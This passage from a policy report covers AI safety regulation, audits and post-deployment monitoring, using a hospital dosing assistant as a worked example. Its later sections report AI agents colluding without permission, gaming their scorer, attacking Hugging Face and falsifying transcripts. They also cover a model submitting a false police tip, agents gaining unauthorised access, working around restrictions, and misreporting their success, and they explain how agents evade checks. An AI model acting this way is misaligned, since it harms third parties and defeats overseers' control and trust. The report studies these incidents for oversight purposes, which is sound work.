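where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would use about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and just below the Californian one. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 2 × 10^25 operations of either would bring the model under SB 53.

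A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control, so a wrong drug dose falls far outside the definition.

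Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. If none did, it can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

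The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's rules, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of its definition requires someone to have been hurt. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

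California's first AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, says that was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap came from a compromise. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed the definitions of some incidents to include only those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

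California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet.

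If the figure of 80 is right, the state learned it through an investigation, and the reporting system that lawmakers built for this purpose may have required few or none of those reports. The public has learned even less from that system, because the state's first anonymised summary of incidents isn't due until 2027.

California's law has been influential despite its limited penalties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report defends the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. It also finds that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment and fuller reports of serious incidents.

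### State laws on outside audits

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how the three states' laws for advanced models rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires developers of the most capable models to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.

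California and Virginia have started with measures aimed at AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian measures that work together. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for outside verifiers. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and helped with the Illinois and California bills, so its optimism about them is unsurprising.

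Illinois risks requiring audits before enough qualified auditors exist, and California could end up with a register of auditors whom no developer has to hire. A state would need both an audit requirement and a register of auditors for either to work well.

### Federal proposals

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

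The review is also hard for outsiders to judge. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A confidential review might still stop a dangerous release, but a hospital can't use it as evidence without knowing what the reviewers tested.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the one American stockbrokers use to regulate their own industry.

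The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress removed the Illinois audit requirement without replacing it, outside review of American developers would depend largely on their promises.

### The White House accord

The most prominent of those promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

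1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

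The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreement. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

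| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
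| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the meeting happens |

The last row is weaker than the others. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for that meeting. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover. Companies face no penalty for missing any of the dates.

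The accord doesn't define an independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might, for example, have helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and the article's remedies, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation, would favour firms like it. The objection is still correct, because a few weeks of testing at the lowest of the four assurance levels and years of full access would both count as hiring an auditor.

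The accord is mostly irrelevant to the hospital because the accord's controls concern hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the auditors report to a committee of the developer's board. Customers may never see the findings unless the developer chooses to publish them.

### Governments as buyers and users

A government can demand evidence as a customer without passing a law. The US Office of Management and Budget did this in two April 2025 memoranda for federal agencies. The first, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's safety or rights. Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If the agency can't see the model, code or data, it must find another way to test, such as sending the service questions and examining its answers. The second,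 M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring what they have bought.

These rules require evidence about the system in the setting where it is used. They bind only federal agencies, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements. But any hospital could copy them into its own contracts.

Procurement rules don't help when an official uses a general chatbot that nobody assessed for the job. In late 2025 West Midlands Police in England prepared intelligence about supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv before the club's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. Its report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. A local safety advisory group received the police evidence and barred the visiting supporters. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first told members of Parliament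 that the force didn't use AI and blamed a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to them, saying the false match came from Microsoft Copilot.

The invented match was one of several items, so it may not have changed the decision. But a police force and a public committee both missed it while considering a question of public safety, and anyone could have caught it by looking up the fixture list. An audit of Microsoft would not have caught it. The force needed a rule requiring someone to trace each factual claim to a source before it goes into a report.

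### Whether outside verification should be compulsory

Companies that assess their own products have a reason to find them safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce this conflict of interest and bring in expertise the developer lacks. But a company can cut a voluntary review short, and it has the most reason to do so when it is racing a competitor to release. A legal requirement to complete the review imposes the same delay on both companies.

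Making the review compulsory achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen lists include measurement standards, a way to tell affected people about failures, and a duty to fix those failures. Rubio-Licht would go further and stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

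Cost is a poor objection to reviewing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues priced the most basic of their assessments at $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. But a firm that sells dosing software and has revenues of $2 million would spend 15 to 30 per cent of them on a review at the same price. Desai warns that such costs could shut smaller firms out. A law can avoid this by matching the depth of the review to the harm the product could do, as regulators already try to do with device classes.

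Capture by industry is a more serious problem, and older sectors show how it happens. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years while a notified body certified its quality system. The company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. After the authorities exposed the fraud in 2010, the EU tightened its rules to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. In the United States, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, an arrangement that congressional investigators criticised after the 737 MAX crashes.

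AI has the same pressures and a smaller pool of experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the Californian office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that their advice was biased, but they do mean that the same small group may write the standards, work for the companies and staff the regulator. California's register could keep out incompetent auditors, but it could also keep out the companies' toughest critics if the standards favour firms the companies already know.

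These failures are more a reason to add particular safeguards than to reject mandatory audits. A voluntary auditor also depends on the company, and has less power than a mandatory one to visit unannounced.

Speed is the hardest objection to answer. If a developer updates its model every two months, an annual audit that tests one version misses the other five. Reviewing each update for 90 days before release would take 540 days for every year of updates, so the reviews would have to overlap or the updates would have to slow down. Reviews of 30 days would take 180 days in total. Slower updates might help on a hospital ward, but they could also delay fixing a security flaw.

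A law can partly address this by adopting the schedule Brundage and colleagues propose, with regular reviews of the company and extra ones after significant changes. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes works on a similar principle. Someone still has to define a significant change, and a definition based on computing power would miss a new tool or a loosened filter.

Compulsory tests could also measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A legal pass mark based on a poor test would reassure people who should be worried, and developers would train their models to pass the test.

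That is a good reason not to fix pass marks now, but a weak reason to oppose compulsory access. Assessors can do much of their work, such as reading incident records, without a perfect test. The largest developers can afford such reviews, and California's experience suggests that governments won't get the information by waiting for it. Lawmakers could require access and publication first, and add pass marks as the tests improve. Products that can injure people, such as dosing software, should still require outside approval in proportion to the harm they could cause, because a public report on the developer won't protect a patient from a faulty link to the hospital's records.

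## Watching the system after approval and investigating failures

Approval covers the hospital's assistant as it was during the tests. The drug guide, the software and the staff will change afterwards, and so may the model, which the hospital doesn't control. Researchers have written little about this problem. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern, with 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether safety evidence stays valid over time. The count doesn't measure the quality of the papers, but it suggests a hospital will find little ready-made advice.

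### How an approved system becomes unsafe

A supplier's update can cause new kinds of error. Errors can also arise if the pharmacists load a new edition of the guide and the search program splits its tables in the wrong places, or if the hospital opens the assistant to a children's ward, where nurses ask questions that the trial didn't include.

The same mistake becomes more serious when a model gains new tools and permissions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that tools turn a model's errors into actions. An assistant that misreads a question could place a wrong drug order instead of just writing a wrong sentence. They also warn about memory that lasts from one session to the next. If the assistant stored a nurse's guess that a patient tolerates a higher dose, it might later present that guess to a colleague as fact.

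Staff can also come to trust the assistant too much. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. They offer no new measurements, but arithmetic supports the worry. At the required rate of 1 harmful error in 10,000 answers, a nurse who asks 500 questions a year would meet one such error every 20 years on average. If an update made the rate ten times worse, she would meet one every two years and might not notice it, so she couldn't tell from her own experience which version she was using.

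Growing trust also makes the requirement stricter. The hospital assumed that one harmful error in 20 would injure a patient, partly because nurses would notice some errors. If nurses stop checking and the figure becomes one in 10, the acceptable rate of harmful errors falls to 1 in 20,000, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### What to log and what to sample

For each answer, the hospital should record:

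- the question, and the answer before and after the checks
- the model version, the system prompt and the edition of the guide
- the passages the search returned, and the patient data with the date of each measurement
- each check's verdict and the rule behind it
- the dose the nurse gave, and any harm that followed

The last item fills a gap in the original design, in which the pharmacists never learned what happened to the patient. Ordinary software should write the log and keep it where the assistant can't alter it.

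An AI's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

Pharmacists can't easily watch the final error rate, because at 1 in 10,000 the hospital would expect only one harmful error every five weeks. They can watch the rate before the checks, which was 2 per cent in the original trial. If they mark 200 randomly chosen answers a week, which takes under seven hours, they should find about four harmful errors. If they start a review whenever they find nine or more, chance alone will trigger one about once a year. If the true rate doubles to 4 per cent, they have a 41 per cent chance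 of starting a review in the first week and an 88 per cent chance within four weeks. The hospital therefore also needs faster alarms.

### When to stop, and who decides

| What the hospital watches | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any unannounced change | Pharmacists read every answer before a nurse acts on it |
| Share of answers the checks stop each day | A rise from the usual 7 per cent to 12 | A pharmacist looks for the cause that day |
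| Weekly sample | Nine harmful errors in 200 answers | Pharmacists read every answer before a nurse acts on it |
| Planted errors | One gets past every check | The assistant stops answering that kind of question |
| How often nurses open the cited passage | Half the rate at approval | Pharmacists test whether nurses still notice wrong answers |
| Injuries | One to which a wrong answer contributed | The pharmacist on duty turns the assistant off, and an investigation begins |

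A sudden fall in the number of stopped answers needs attention too, since the checking program may have broken.

Any pharmacist on duty should be able to turn the assistant off without asking permission, but only the chief pharmacist should turn it back on, after recording the cause and the remedy. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless stop usually does less harm than a missed danger.

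Stopping the assistant still disrupts nurses' work, because they use it to look up doses. They can use the printed guide and call the pharmacist or the deputy, but after a year with the assistant, some may never have looked up a dose on that ward without it. Repeating the one-hour rehearsal every month would keep them in practice. A pharmacist who knows that the wards can manage without the assistant will also hesitate less to stop it in an emergency.

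### A supplier's update, step by step

Suppose the supplier announces a new model version two weeks ahead, and the contract lets the hospital keep the old one for another month. The pharmacists run the 1,000 questions from the original trial through the new version in a test copy of the system. They have already marked the old answers, so they only need to mark new answers that differ in dose, unit or warning. Software compares the two sets and finds 120 of these, which take four hours to mark, whereas all 1,000 would take 33.

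The new version corrects 14 of the old version's 20 harmful errors but makes 9 new ones, for a total of 15. Its true rate of harmful errors could plausibly be as high as 2.3 per cent. That is still within the safety case's limit of 2.9 per cent, so an assessor who looked only at the total would approve the update.

But six of the nine new errors give a child's total daily dose as a single dose. The pharmacists had planted no such errors when they tested the checks. They now plant 100, and the checks miss 12 because the table of limits lists daily totals for some drugs. The hospital therefore sends questions about children to the pharmacist until it has corrected the table and repeated the test.

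For adults, the hospital introduces the new version on one ward for a week, with a pharmacist reading each answer first, while the other wards keep the old version. If the supplier had replaced the model without notice, pharmacists would have had to read all of the hospital's roughly 274 daily answers, about nine hours' work a day, until they had repeated the tests.

### What investigators learned about OpenAI's agents

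Monitoring can show that something went wrong without showing why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log their models' misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR soon carried out such an investigation.

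In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what led to it. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to beat in the intended way. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages without permission and looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that those who joined the attack mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

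The test setup made this possible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could communicate through a shared service. OpenAI had also turned off its filters against cyberattacks for the test. METR thinks these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had not agreed to assess the filters.

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so it had missed or underestimated an earlier warning.

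Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read messages from the agents' main board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that they had transcripts covering a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. An investigator at the hospital could check the assistant's log in a similar way, by picking doses from patients' charts and looking for the matching answers in the log.

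The evidence had other weaknesses. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts while testing ways to disguise their actions. METR found only small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones. The three investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an action was malicious. The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for the other 95 per cent, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

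OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems or how training produced the behaviour. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did and why, but weak evidence about why OpenAI failed to stop them.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that an investigation on such terms can't be called independent. METR acknowledges that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions. A hospital should give its investigators the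 right to choose their own questions and publish the answers, subject to patients' privacy.

### Claude's false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude models. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

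Anthropic had connected the model to live websites and told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A rule that blocked every form submission unless someone had approved it would have prevented the false tip without any judgement about its content.

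The model sent the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This external check worked, and Anthropic calls the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. But because no detective saw the tip, nobody outside Anthropic was likely to complain about it. Wrong answers can go unnoticed in a hospital in the same way if a check stops them and nobody reviews what it stopped.

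Companies can miss serious incidents for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An evaluation partner's tests were supposed to have no internet access but did. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, before METR had read any of them. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

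Outside testers can also cause incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately turned on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Independent assessors therefore need their own limits on what a model can access.

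### When a model works against its checks

The calculation in the hospital's safety case assumes that errors are accidental. A capable model trying to get past a check can search for whatever the check misses, so the miss rate measured with planted errors is no longer reliable.

The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one finds a gap. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can exchange messages, all of them can then use the gap.

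A check also protects only the routes that pass through it. OpenAI's agents communicated through a service that nobody had intended for messages, and Claude used a form its instructions had not covered. Another reviewer of final answers would have closed neither route. If agents falsify their records, or the AI that reads those records sides with them, investigators may not learn which route the agents used.

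Safety work inside the model can reduce how often it looks for a way around restrictions. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", and is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. The contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes persistence as valuable but able to "amplify misalignment". The training is difficult because customers want agents that keep trying when a task is hard. Existing training had not solved the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol was already in public use when some of its agents joined the attack.

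External controls can still limit the damage because something other than the model decides whether an action goes ahead. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Kasneci and Kasneci would let software carry out low-risk actions automatically, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification of high-risk ones.

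The hospital's assistant can read a record and display text, so even an uncooperative model would have few ways to get round the checks. If the IT department wants to let it place drug orders, the hospital should first test how the model behaves when something blocks it. Pharmacists could use a test copy of the system to give it 300 varied orders that its permissions forbid, then count how often it reports the problem and how often it tries another way. If it never tried another way, that would suggest it does so in fewer than about 1 in 100 such cases. A model that recognised the test might behave differently on the ward, so the hospital should still withhold any permission that would let one successful workaround injure a patient.
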